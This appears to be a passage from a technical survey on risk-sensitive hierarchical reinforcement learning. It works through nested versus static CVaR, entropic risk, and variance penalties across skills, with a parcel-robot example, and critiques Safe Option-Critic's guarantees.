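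In Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures, the one-stage risk depends on the past only through the current state. A manager therefore needs no memory beyond that state to compare skills by their values of $\rho(L+R(s')\mid s)$, just as it would compare expected returns, and choose the skill with the lowest value.

Under nested risk, limits on individual skills add up if they hold from every permitted start state. Suppose ρ is monotone and translation-invariant, and the loss L of every skill satisfies ρ(L | s) ≤ c from each permitted start state s. Then the nested risk of n skill calls is at most nc.

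The proof works backwards. The last call has a risk of at most c from any state. Now suppose that the risk of everything after call i is at most (n − i)c, whatever state call i ends in. Then

$$R_i(s)\le\rho\big(L_i+(n-i)c\,\big|\,s\big)=\rho(L_i\mid s)+(n-i)c\le(n-i+1)c.$$

The first step uses monotonicity, the equality uses translation invariance, and the last step uses the skill's limit. Repeating the argument backward to the first call gives a bound of nc.

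The argument does not require independence or subadditivity. It also allows negative losses (gains), whereas the bound on static CVaR required losses to be non-negative. The manager may choose each skill based on what has happened so far. If c is non-negative, the bound also holds for runs with fewer than n calls.

The same proof applies when skills have different limits, so a manager can allocate a risk budget call by call, as it can with violation probabilities, and keep the nested risk of the run within that budget.

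However, a bound on nested risk may provide little information about the total loss. VaR is monotone and translation-invariant, so the proof applies to it. At ε = 5%, two independent skills that each lose €100 with probability 4% have a nested VaR of zero, but the VaR of their total loss is €100.

### How far nested CVaR can be from static CVaR

In the two-state example with the risky skill, the remaining CVaR is €1 from both s₁ and s₂. The input to the calculation at the first boundary is therefore a certain loss of €1, so the nested CVaR is €1, while the static CVaR is €1.45. If the designer merges the two skills into one, only one stage remains and the nested CVaR rises to €1.45, although the robot behaves as before.

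Nested CVaR can also be much too high. If a hundred independent calls each lose €10 with probability 1%, the nested CVaR at ε = 10% is €100, while the static CVaR is about €30. The gap can be large even with two calls. Suppose the first skill ends in a bad state 10% of the time, and the next skill loses €10 from that state with probability 10%. At the same ε, the CVaR of the remaining loss is €10 from the bad state and zero otherwise, so the nested CVaR is €10. But only 1% of runs lose anything, so the static CVaR is €1.

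The overestimate arises because, in the dual form of CVaR, each stage can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $1/\varepsilon$. Over $n$ stages, the probability of a whole run can be multiplied by up to $1/\varepsilon^n$. Nested CVaR therefore never exceeds the static CVaR at a tail fraction of $\varepsilon^n$. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$, this tail is the worst 1% of runs for two skills and the worst one in ten billion for ten skills.

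Iancu and colleagues turn this into a comparison at the operator's own tail fraction. If losses are non-negative and the stages use tail fractions $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$, the nested CVaR is at most

$$\max\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\cdots\varepsilon_n}\Big)$$

times the static CVaR at ε. With two stages at 10%, the factor is 10, which the bad-state example reaches.

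They also show which other nested measures reliably bound static CVaR. The table applies five of them to the two-state example, where the static CVaR is €1.45.

| Measure at the first boundary | Measure within the next skill | Nested risk | Relation to static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | CVaR | €1 | can be above or below |
| Mean | CVaR | €1 | never above |
| CVaR | Mean | €1 | never above |
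| Worst case | CVaR | €1 | can be above or below |
| CVaR | Worst case | €10 | never below |

In the fourth row, choosing the worse of the two states doesn't help, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. The CVaR from each state already leaves out the part of the loss that matters. The caution has to come in the last stage, and in this example it makes the estimate almost seven times too high.

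An underestimate with a known correction factor can be more useful than an overestimate. Suppose the first skill has ten equally likely end states, the next skill has ten equally likely outcomes from each, and the operator wants the static CVaR at 4%. The best nested CVaR that never overestimates it uses 20%, the square root of 4%, at both stages. For non-negative losses, the static CVaR is at most twice this underestimate. The best nested CVaR that never underestimates it uses the worst case at both stages and can be four times the static CVaR. Iancu and colleagues find that, for two stages with equally likely branches, the best underestimate is always closer than the best overestimate. But with more stages, its correction factor takes much more computation.

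Researchers disagree about whether a planner should use static or nested risk measures. Coache and Jaimungal use nested measures because static ones lead to plans that a decision maker would later want to abandon. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, report the opposing arguments that nested measures are hard to interpret and can be too conservative, and that people who speak of an acceptable risk usually mean the risk of the final outcome. An operator who runs a thousand deliveries a day has good reason to prefer a static measure. The average cost of the worst hundred deliveries is the static CVaR at 10%, and the operator bears that cost whether or not each robot's choices looked sensible along the way.

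### A tail fraction that changes along the way

Static CVaR has an exact backward formula, the relation of Pflug and Pichler from the previous section, but the tail fraction in it changes from state to state. A fraction y becomes $y_s=y\,\zeta_s/p_s$ in the next state s. For the risky plan, 10% becomes 19% in s₁ and 1% in s₂. The average of the new fractions, weighted by the state probabilities, equals the old fraction: 0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 1% = 10%.

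A team cannot set these fractions when it certifies a skill, because they depend on the rest of the plan. If the manager uses the safe skill in s₂, the worst 10% of runs all pass through s₂ and the fraction there is 20%. If the skill in s₁ lost €20 instead of €1, the worst runs would all pass through s₁, and the losses in s₂ would not affect the CVaR. So no single tail fraction for testing the skill in s₂ gives the right figure for every manager.

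Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone tried to plan with the changing fraction in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). Their algorithm stores a value for each pair of state and tail fraction. For each possible division of the tail among the next states, it finds the best action in each state, then takes the division with the highest risk. They claimed that this gives an optimal policy.

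Hau and colleagues showed that it may not, and the two-state example with a choice in s₂ has the same problem. Let ζ be the share of the worst runs that pass through s₂. The runs through s₁ contribute 1 − ζ to the CVaR. If ζ is at least 5%, the runs through s₂ contribute €0.50 with the risky skill or 1.2ζ with the safe one. The algorithm chooses the smaller contribution separately for each ζ, which gives

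$$(1-\zeta)+\min(0.5,\;1.2\zeta).$$

The highest value is €1.08, at ζ = 5/12. No plan can achieve the risk the algorithm has calculated, because the static CVaR is €1.45 with the risky skill, €1.20 with the safe one, and never below €1.20 when the manager chooses between them at random.

In the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state pays 10. The other offers a choice between a return of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and otherwise wins 100. At ε = 50%, the calculation predicts an average return of 4 over the worst half of runs, but no policy can achieve more than 0.

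The method fails because it optimises the actions inside the search for the worst division of the tail, when the choice of policy should come first. For VaR the order makes no difference. In terms of losses, VaR satisfies

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(L)=\min_{y}\,\max_s\,\mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}(L\mid s),\qquad \sum_s p_s y_s\le\varepsilon.$$

For VaR, the planner minimises over both the division of the tail and the actions. The two minimisations can go in either order, so Hau and colleagues obtain a correct planning method. Shabadi and Alur's BucketedVaR algorithm also minimises over both the path and the division of the tail.

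### Why one policy cannot serve every tail fraction

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failure to policies whose actions depend on the tail fraction. The backward formula gives the exact CVaR for a policy that depends only on the state. If the policy also depends on the tail fraction, the formula may underestimate the risk but never overestimates it.

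In the two-state example, the algorithm's policy in s₂ uses the safe skill if the tail fraction there is below 8.3% and the risky skill if it is above. The calculation arrives at exactly 8.3%, where the two skills are equally good. If the robot uses the risky skill, the worst 10% of its runs include 1% of those through s₂, but at 1% the policy uses the safe skill. If the robot uses the safe skill, the fraction is 20%, and at 20% the policy uses the risky skill. No tail fraction in s₂ is therefore consistent with both the policy and the resulting losses. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated risk is exact only if a consistent assignment of tail fractions exists.

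A better algorithm would not solve the whole problem. Godbout and Durand prove that in some environments no single deterministic policy is optimal for every operator when only the initial tail fraction changes. Chow, Tamar and the others had hoped that such a policy would always exist. In Godbout and Durand's example, operators with initial tail fractions of 25%, 50% and 75% all have a fraction of 50% when they reach the same state, but each needs a different action there.

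The two-state example produces the same conflict. An operator with ε = 0.5% should use the safe skill in s₂, which gives a CVaR of €1.20 instead of €10. An operator with ε = 30% should use the risky skill, which gives a CVaR of €1.15 instead of €1.20. The tail fraction in s₂ is 1% under each operator's best plan, so a policy that depends only on the state and the fraction must act the same way for both. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each intended tail fraction.

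Planning methods that track the loss so far, rather than a tail fraction, do not have this problem, but the learner may get no signal until the run ends. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the signal over the run. The minimisation form of CVaR penalises the amount by which the total loss exceeds a threshold ν. Suppose ν is €5 and three steps lose €4, €3 and €2. The total exceeds the threshold by €4, and the older method applies the whole penalty at the end. The new method penalises each increase in the excess when it happens, so without discounting the penalties are €0, €2 and €2.

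The total charge is the same, so the best policy is too. Muni and colleagues prove that with discounting, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded initial guess, and each update multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. One training run gives the best policies for all tail fractions, up to the error from dividing the running loss into a finite grid. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand because the policy here uses the running loss, and operators with different tail fractions start from different thresholds. But the running loss depends on all the earlier skills, so a limit on a single skill cannot replace it.

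### Entropic risk, where the limits do add up

One family of risk measures makes nested and static risk equal. The entropic risk of a loss is

$$\rho_\theta(L)=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta L}\big],$$

where a larger θ > 0 gives more weight to large losses. As θ falls towards zero, the entropic risk approaches the mean, and as θ grows it approaches the worst possible loss.

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the calculation can go through the skills one at a time. An every-start limit of c means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta L_i}\mid s]\le e^{\theta c}$ from each permitted start state. Taking the expectation over the last call first gives

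$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta(L_1+\dots+L_n)}\big]\le e^{\theta c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta(L_1+\dots+L_{n-1})}\big]\le\dots\le e^{\theta nc}.$$

The static entropic risk of the total loss is therefore at most nc. With CVaR, the same kind of limit guarantees only an upper bound of n(2 − ε)c.

The ranking of the two plans also stays the same from s₂ and from the start:

| θ (per euro) | Risky skill, from s₂ | Safe skill, from s₂ | Risky plan, from the start | Safe plan, from the start |
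|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €0.17 | €1.20 | €0.59 | €1.10 |
| 1 | €5.40 | €1.20 | €4.72 | €1.10 |

At θ = 0.1 the risky skill is better at both times, and at θ = 1 the safe skill is.

An entropic limit also bounds the probability of a large total loss. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. Applying this to $e^{\theta L}$ gives

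$$\mathbb{P}(L\ge d)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta L}]}{e^{\theta d}}\le e^{\theta(nc-d)}.$$

For ten calls with c = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability of losing at least d = 10 is at most $e^{5-10}$, or 0.7%. If d is below nc, the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless.

A bound on static CVaR follows as well. Let A be the worst fraction ε of runs, with a mean loss of CVaR. By Jensen's inequality, $e^{\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}}$ is at most the mean of $e^{\theta L}$ over A, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta L}]/\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives

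$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le\rho_\theta(L)+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\theta}\le nc+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\theta}.$$

The extra term does not grow with the number of calls.

The doorway skill scuffs the parcel in 3% of runs, at a cost of €10, and has a collision in 1%, at a cost of €100. If these probabilities are the same from every start state, the entropic risk of one call at θ = 0.03 per euro is €6.11. The probability of losing at least €200 over ten calls is then at most 1.6%, and the true value is 0.4% if the calls are independent. The CVaR of the total at ε = 5% is at most €161, compared with the earlier bound of €507 from the skill's CVaR limit of €26 and a true value of about €114 for independent calls.

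The team has to choose θ carefully. At θ = 1, the entropic risk of one doorway call is about €95, nearly the full cost of a collision, because $e^{100}$ outweighs everything else in the average. Instead of committing to one value, the team can certify the skill at several values of θ and let the operator use the best bound. Testing is also demanding, because a test with no collisions would greatly underestimate the risk. At θ = 0.03, collisions account for about 95% of the amount by which the average of $e^{\theta L}$ exceeds 1.

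Minimising the CVaR bound over θ gives another risk measure, the entropic value at risk (EVaR). The best θ depends on the distribution of the total loss, so the simple rule for adding limits does not apply to EVaR. Hau and colleagues show that a backward formula for EVaR published in 2022 underestimates the risk of some policies, even when the policy is fixed in advance. They derive a correct formula for fixed policies, but it fails for planning, as the CVaR formula does.

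### Why there are no other exceptions

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (2009) that entropic risk is essentially the only measure with these advantages. Their theorem concerns monotone, translation-invariant risk measures that meet three further conditions:

- Law invariance: the risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total loss.
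- Time consistency: the rankings of plans never reverse in the way described above.
- Relevance: a loss that is never negative and has some chance of being positive has a positive risk.

The theorem also assumes that new randomness can arrive at every one of an unlimited number of time steps. Under these conditions the measure must be entropic, with the mean and the worst case as limits. (Without a requirement of convexity, θ may also be negative, which makes the measure risk-seeking.)

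Static CVaR satisfies law invariance and relevance but not time consistency. Nested CVaR is time-consistent but not law-invariant. In the example, merging the two skills changed nested CVaR from €1 to €1.45 without changing the distribution of the total loss. Coherent risk measures must also be positively homogeneous, which means that doubling every loss doubles the risk. The only coherent measures that meet the theorem's conditions are the mean and the worst case.

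### The effect of discounting

As with static CVaR, discounting keeps the nested bound finite when there is no limit on the number of calls. If c is not negative and limits each skill's loss as measured from the start of its own call, the nested risk of n calls is at most

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.99 this is 63.4c for a hundred calls, and it never exceeds 100c.

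The same bound holds for the static entropic risk of the discounted total, but the reversal returns if θ is fixed. Multiplying a later loss by $\gamma^t$ has the same effect on its exponential as reducing θ to $\theta\gamma^t$. Suppose θ = 0.5 per euro, γ = 0.99 and the first skill takes 100 steps. When the robot reaches s₂, the risky skill has an entropic risk of €1.81, so the safe skill, at €1.20, is better. When the same choice is evaluated from the start, the effective θ is 0.18 and the risky skill's entropic risk is €0.28, so the risky skill is better.

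The manager can avoid this reversal by using $\theta\gamma^t$ at time t instead of resetting θ at each skill boundary. A team that has certified a skill at θ does not have to test it again, because entropic risk never rises when θ falls. The drawback is that the robot becomes less risk-averse the longer it runs, until it is minimising roughly the average loss.

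## Why variance penalties inside skills miss variance between them

A variance penalty computed inside one skill does not account for how the skills' returns vary together or for the states in which each skill leaves the robot, and the variance of a run's total return depends on both.

### Covariance between skills

Let $R_i$ be the return from call i over whole runs from the initial state, with $R_i=0$ if the run ends before that call. The variance of the total is

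$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i R_i\Big)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(R_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j).$$

The covariance of two returns is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if good results tend to occur together and negative if a good result in one tends to accompany a bad result in the other. Separate penalties on the skills can account for each skill's variance but not for the covariances between skills.

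Suppose ten calls each have a variance of 1. Their variances sum to 10, and each of the 45 pairs of calls has a covariance between −1 and 1. If the calls are independent, the total has a variance of 10. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance is 10 + 2 × 45 = 100. If each even-numbered call exactly offsets the call before it, the variance is 0. A penalty of ψ times each call's variance subtracts a total of 10ψ in all three cases.

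A weak correlation matters more as the run gets longer, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

| Calls (variance 1 each) | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,090 | 10,000 |

Reducing one skill's variance can even raise the total variance. Suppose that at busy times the corridor takes the parcel robot a minute longer than average, but the lift runs more often and comes a minute sooner. At quiet times the corridor takes a minute less and the lift comes a minute later, so deliveries always take the same time. A variance penalty might lead the corridor skill to adjust its speed so that the corridor takes equally long at all hours. Delivery times would then vary with the wait for the lift.

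Even if skill calls covary, the total variance is at most n²v when each of the n calls has a variance of at most v over whole runs, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. But a call's variance over whole runs depends on the manager, and limiting its variance from each start state does not control it.

### No variance in any skill, and 2,500 overall

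Suppose the pick-up skill takes one of two parcels with equal probability and earns nothing itself. The hand-over skill then always earns €100 for one parcel and nothing for the other. The variance of each skill's return is zero from every start state, but the whole delivery earns €0 or €100 with equal probability, so its mean is €50 and its variance is 50² = 2,500.

The law of total variance shows where this comes from. If R is the total return and S is the state in which the pick-up ends, then

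$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid S)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid S]\big).$$

The first term, the average variance that remains once the robot holds a particular parcel, is zero. The second term, the variance of the expected return across the two parcels, is 2,500. The covariance between the two skills' returns is also zero, because the pick-up always earns the same amount.

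If the valuable parcel earned €1,000, the variance would be 250,000, and both skills would still have zero variance from every start state. So an every-start variance limit, even a limit of zero, does not bound the trajectory's variance. An every-start CVaR limit does better for non-negative losses because it also caps the mean loss from each state, which a variance limit does not.

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with the same structure. State 2 earns 1 in every period, which is worth 2 at a discount factor of 0.5, and state 1 earns nothing. One plan moves from state 1 to state 2 immediately, while the other stays in state 1 forever. Both plans have zero variance from either state. Sobel then adds a random first period that moves the system from state 1 to state 2 with probability a. The variance becomes a(1 − a)/4 under the plan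 that moves and a(1 − a) under the plan that stays. The plans have the same variance from every later state but not from the start, so variance is not time-consistent.

A team can recover a bound by limiting the mean as well. Suppose each skill's variance is at most v from every permitted start state, and its expected return from those states always lies within a range of width w that includes zero. A quantity confined to a range of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so by the law of total variance each call has a variance of at most v + w²/4 over whole runs. Adding standard deviations then gives

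$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\Big)\le n^2\Big(v+\frac{w^2}{4}\Big)$$

for at most n calls, whatever the manager does. (The range must include zero because a call that never happens returns zero.) For the hand-over skill, v = 0 and w = 100, so one call contributes at most 2,500, which is exact here.

### Splitting the variance into TD errors

A different repair gives a bound that grows with n instead of n², but it requires information about the manager. It uses the TD error

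$$\delta_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t),$$

where, from here on, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for one time step and V(s) is the true expected return from s to the end of the run, across all later skills. While a skill is running, the state must also record which skill it is.

Let $G_t$ be the actual discounted return from time t onwards. Since $G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma G_{t+1}$, its deviation from the expected value splits into two parts:

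$$G_t-V(S_t)=\delta_t+\gamma\big(G_{t+1}-V(S_{t+1})\big).$$

The TD error is the surprise in the current step, and the other term is the surprise still to come. Squaring both sides and averaging over runs from state s produces a cross term, $2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t(G_{t+1}-V(S_{t+1}))\mid S_t=s]$. Once the robot has received its reward and reached the next state, $\delta_t$ is a fixed number, and $G_{t+1}$ equals $V(S_{t+1})$ on average. The cross term is therefore zero, which leaves a recursion for the variance σ²(s) of the return from s:

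$$\sigma^2(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_t^2+\gamma^2\sigma^2(S_{t+1})\mid S_t=s\big].$$

Applying this repeatedly from the initial state $s_0$ gives

$$\sigma^2(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{2t}\delta_t^2\Big].$$

The variance of the return is thus the expected discounted sum of squared TD errors. It has no covariance terms because the TD errors are uncorrelated, even though the skills' returns may be strongly correlated.

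Sobel proved an equivalent recursion that replaces the squared TD error with the variance of the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state. He also gave a version for semi-Markov decision processes, which covers the manager's choices between skills. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) expresses the recursion in squared TD errors, so a learner can estimate variance with the same method it uses for value, by treating δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor.

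Without discounting, the expected return in the parcel example is €50 until the gripper closes. It then becomes €100 or €0, so the TD error is 0 + 100 − 50 = 50 or 0 + 0 − 50 = −50. Its square is 2,500 either way. During the hand-over, the robot receives exactly what V predicts, so every TD error is zero. All the variance therefore comes from the transition that ends the pick-up skill.

The calculation must use the state the robot actually reaches. If it used the average value over possible next states, the TD error at the end of the pick-up would be 0 + 50 − 50 = 0, and the calculation would miss the variance.

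### A charge that depends on the manager

If the expected sum of squared TD errors during one skill call is at most v from every permitted start state, the variance of an undiscounted run of n calls is at most nv. If the number of calls is a random variable N, the variance is at most v·E[N]. With discounting, it is at most v/(1 − γ²) even if the manager never stops calling skills, which is about 50v for γ = 0.99.

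But a skill's charge depends on what the manager does after the skill ends, so a team cannot certify the charge for managers that do not exist yet. Suppose that after the robot delivers the worthless parcel, and only then, a new manager sends it on a second job that always earns €100. Every run now earns €100 whichever parcel the robot picks up, so the pick-up skill's charge falls from 2,500 to zero, although the skill has not changed.

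If the designer instead computes TD errors with a value function that counts rewards only until the skill ends, the penalty no longer depends on the manager, but it also no longer bounds the variance of the run. In the parcel example, every TD error computed with this function is zero.

Smaller errors in V distort the variance estimate less. Sherstan and colleagues show that if the squared error in V and the resulting cross term are both at most e, the recursion is off by at most 3e at each step. When they tested random errors in V on a small simulated problem, the squared-TD-error method tended to overestimate the variance, which is the safer direction. A value function that ignores the manager can cause the method to underestimate it, as the parcel example shows.

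The penalty works as intended when one value function covers the whole run. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a single policy without skills, in a four-room grid. Reaching the goal earned 50. Crossing a patch of frozen states earned random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, so maximising average return alone gave no incentive to avoid the patch. The penalised learner took a different hallway, and its return had a similar mean but much lower variance. On simulated walking robots, the penalty reduced variance with a slight loss of average return. Very large values of ψ discouraged exploration and worsened performance.

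*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) penalizes the variance of the whole return, replacing the learned variance estimate with a statistical one, and reports up to 83% lower return variance on a simple navigation benchmark. Jain and Precup's *Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance* applies the TD-error recursion to state-option pairs.

Some hierarchical methods already judge low-level behaviour by its effect on the whole run, although not to limit risk. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model that sets itself subgoals and then takes actions to reach them. It scores each action by how much the action changes the expected return to the end of the run. The paper proves that this method reduces the variance of the training signal, but the proof does not cover the variance of the return, so it provides no safety bound. The planner and executor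 are also one model trained together, so the executor was never independent of the planner.

### Per-step volatility

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, bound the variance of the return using single-step rewards. Let J be the policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Reward volatility is the average squared deviation of a step's reward from J:

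$$\nu^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-J)^2\big],\qquad \mathrm{Var}(G_0)\le\frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Without discounting, the same argument shows that the variance of the return of a run with n calls is at most n² times the average squared deviation per call. In the parcel example, the two calls return €0 each when the parcel is worthless, and €0 and €100 when it is valuable. The average return per call is €25, and the average squared deviation from it is 1,875. Multiplying by 2² gives a bound of 7,500, above the true variance of 2,500.

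This bound works because it compares every return with one average, J, for the whole policy. Handing over the valuable parcel always earns €100, which is predictable from the start state but €75 above the policy's average. A team testing the hand-over skill alone does not know that average. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that J also makes the penalised reward change with the policy, so standard methods that assume a fixed reward do not apply directly. In a hierarchy, a new manager changes the penalty even on unchanged skills.

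Reward volatility can also be high when the return has no variance. Bisi and colleagues describe a deterministic environment in which two policies both have zero return variance, but one has 100 times the volatility of the other. They want to penalise this volatility because a bank monitors its trading positions every day. But the penalty could rule out good plans for an operator who cares only about the total. In their portfolio experiment, however, minimising volatility gave almost the same trade-off between mean and variance as penalising return variance directly.

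### Finding a plan with low variance

The recursion computes the variance for a fixed manager and fixed skills, but choosing the manager is much harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves a given mean within a given variance, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Even deciding whether a policy with zero variance exists is NP-hard.

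The proof uses steps that have no variance of their own. With probability 1/2, the run ends immediately with a return of zero. Otherwise it passes through a series of states, each with its own number r, and the policy chooses to gain or lose exactly r. The run has zero variance only if the chosen gains and losses cancel. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the policy can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8. With 3, 5 and 7, the closest possible total to zero is 1 or −1, which gives a variance of 0.25. Taking all three gains gives a variance of 56.25. Deciding whether a list of numbers can cancel in this way is known to be NP-hard.

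The problem is even harder for policies that use only the time and the current state, as many managers in hierarchical systems do. For these policies, it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. For policies that can also use the return so far, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an exact algorithm that runs in manageable time when the rewards are small whole numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem over a fixed number of steps as lacking an efficient method.

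### What a variance bound is worth

If an operator knows the mean μ and variance σ² of the total loss L, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a loss far above the mean:

$$\mathbb{P}(L\ge\mu+a)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+a^2}\qquad\text{for } a>0.$$

The parcel robot's original doorway skill has an expected loss of €1.30 and a variance of about 101. If its loss probabilities are the same from every start state, the total loss over ten calls has a mean of €13 and a variance of about 1,013. The probability of losing at least €200 is then at most 1,013/(1,013 + 187²), or 2.8%. The entropic bound was 1.6%, and the true probability is 0.4%.

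For CVaR, variance does slightly better than entropic risk in this example. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the dual form of CVaR, gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 5%, this is €152, compared with the entropic bound of €161 and a true value of about €114.

Both results need the variance of the whole run. If the team knows only that each call has a variance of at most 101.3 and an expected loss between €0 and €1.30 from every start state, the variance bound that holds for any manager is about 10,170. The team can then conclude from Cantelli's inequality only that the probability of losing €200 is at most 23%.

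A variance bound is a weak guarantee against rare disasters. To show with Cantelli's inequality that a loss €100 above the mean has a probability of at most one in a million, an operator needs a variance of about 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 cents. Few useful robots would meet this requirement. Skills with very different risks can also have the same variance. It is about 100 for a skill that gains or loses €10 with equal probability, for one that loses €10,000 once in a million runs, and for one that gains €10,000 once in a million runs.

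As with entropic risk, a test without collisions underestimates the doorway skill's variance. A test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no collisions, and its variance estimate would then usually be about 3 instead of 101.

A penalty on the variance of the whole run can also lead a manager to refuse a guaranteed reward because the run has already gone well. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process in which the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing 0 after a first reward of 1, and 1 otherwise, gives a mean of 1 and no variance. With a penalty weight ψ above 2, the second policy scores higher.

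## What risk-averse option-critic methods guarantee

Researchers have added risk terms to the option-critic architecture and similar hierarchies. Some of these terms cover a single time step, and others cover the whole run. None of the methods below comes with a proof that the trained system stays within a stated risk level. The methods that control risk over the whole run do so only for the manager they train alongside the skills.

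### A penalty on the first step

In Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues define the controllability of a state and skill as the negative of the mean squared TD error there. Their objective adds it to the expected return, but only for the first state and skill of a run:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[Q(s_0,\omega_0)-\psi\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\delta^2(s_0,\omega_0,a)\big]\Big].$$

The penalty changes only the skills' policies, one of the system's three parts. Each update makes the first action of the run less likely, in proportion to ψδ². The manager picks skills by expected return alone. The stopping rules keep the ordinary option-critic update, because Jain and colleagues assume that each skill handles its own safety through its policy. In their interpretation, making each skill safe in this way "translates to an overall risk-averse behavior".

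A small example shows why this does not follow. Suppose the parcel robot's pick-up skill first reaches towards one of two shelves and then closes its gripper. Parcels on the left shelf earn €100 or nothing with equal probability, and those on the right always earn €45. The result of reaching towards either shelf is predictable, so the first TD error is zero for both. The skill therefore reaches left, where the average is €50, however large ψ is. With a penalty on the variance of the whole return, it would reach right instead. At ψ = 0.01, the left shelf scores 50 − 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, and the right shelf scores 45.

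The formula for the TD error has a separate problem. The 2018 paper averages over the possible next states:

$$\delta=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s',\omega)-Q_U(s,\omega,a).$$

But it also defines $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$, the value of taking action a within skill ω, as the sum of the first two terms. With exact values, δ is zero for every action, so the penalty disappears and the objective is just the expected return.

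The algorithm computes δ from the reward and next state that the robot actually gets, rather than from this formula, so δ² stays positive wherever outcomes vary. This does penalize variable outcomes, but the derivation does not apply to the sampled error, because several terms cancel only for the averaged error. Early in training, the sampled error also includes mistakes in the value estimates, so the penalty discourages actions whose values the system has not yet learned.

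### What Safe Option-Critic achieved

Jain and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of four rooms. Reaching the goal earns 50, and a patch of frozen squares gives random rewards between −15 and 15 that average zero. They trained four skills for 600 episodes and repeated the experiment 200 times. Without the penalty, the robot used the frozen hallway and the safe one about equally often. With the penalty set to ψ = 0.05, it mostly took the safe hallway, and its return varied less.

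Random starting squares probably explain how a first-step penalty had this effect. If a run begins next to the frozen patch, the penalty discourages stepping onto it. A skill's policy depends on the square, so the robot also avoids the patch when it reaches the same square later in another run. The frozen rewards have a variance of 75, so the penalty for one step is 0.05 × 75 = 3.75, which is more than a seven-step detour takes off the discounted value of the goal (at most 3.4). If a delivery robot always started at its charging station, the penalty would apply only there.

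The two versions differed in step size as well as in ψ. Jain and colleagues tuned each version separately, and the best step size for the value estimates was 0.1 without the penalty and 0.5 with it, so some of the difference in behaviour may come from the step sizes.

On cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the penalty reduced the variance of the return and sped up learning. A deep-learning version of the option-critic with the same penalty was then trained on three Atari games for 80 million frames. The table gives average scores over 100 games, with standard deviations in brackets.

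| ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

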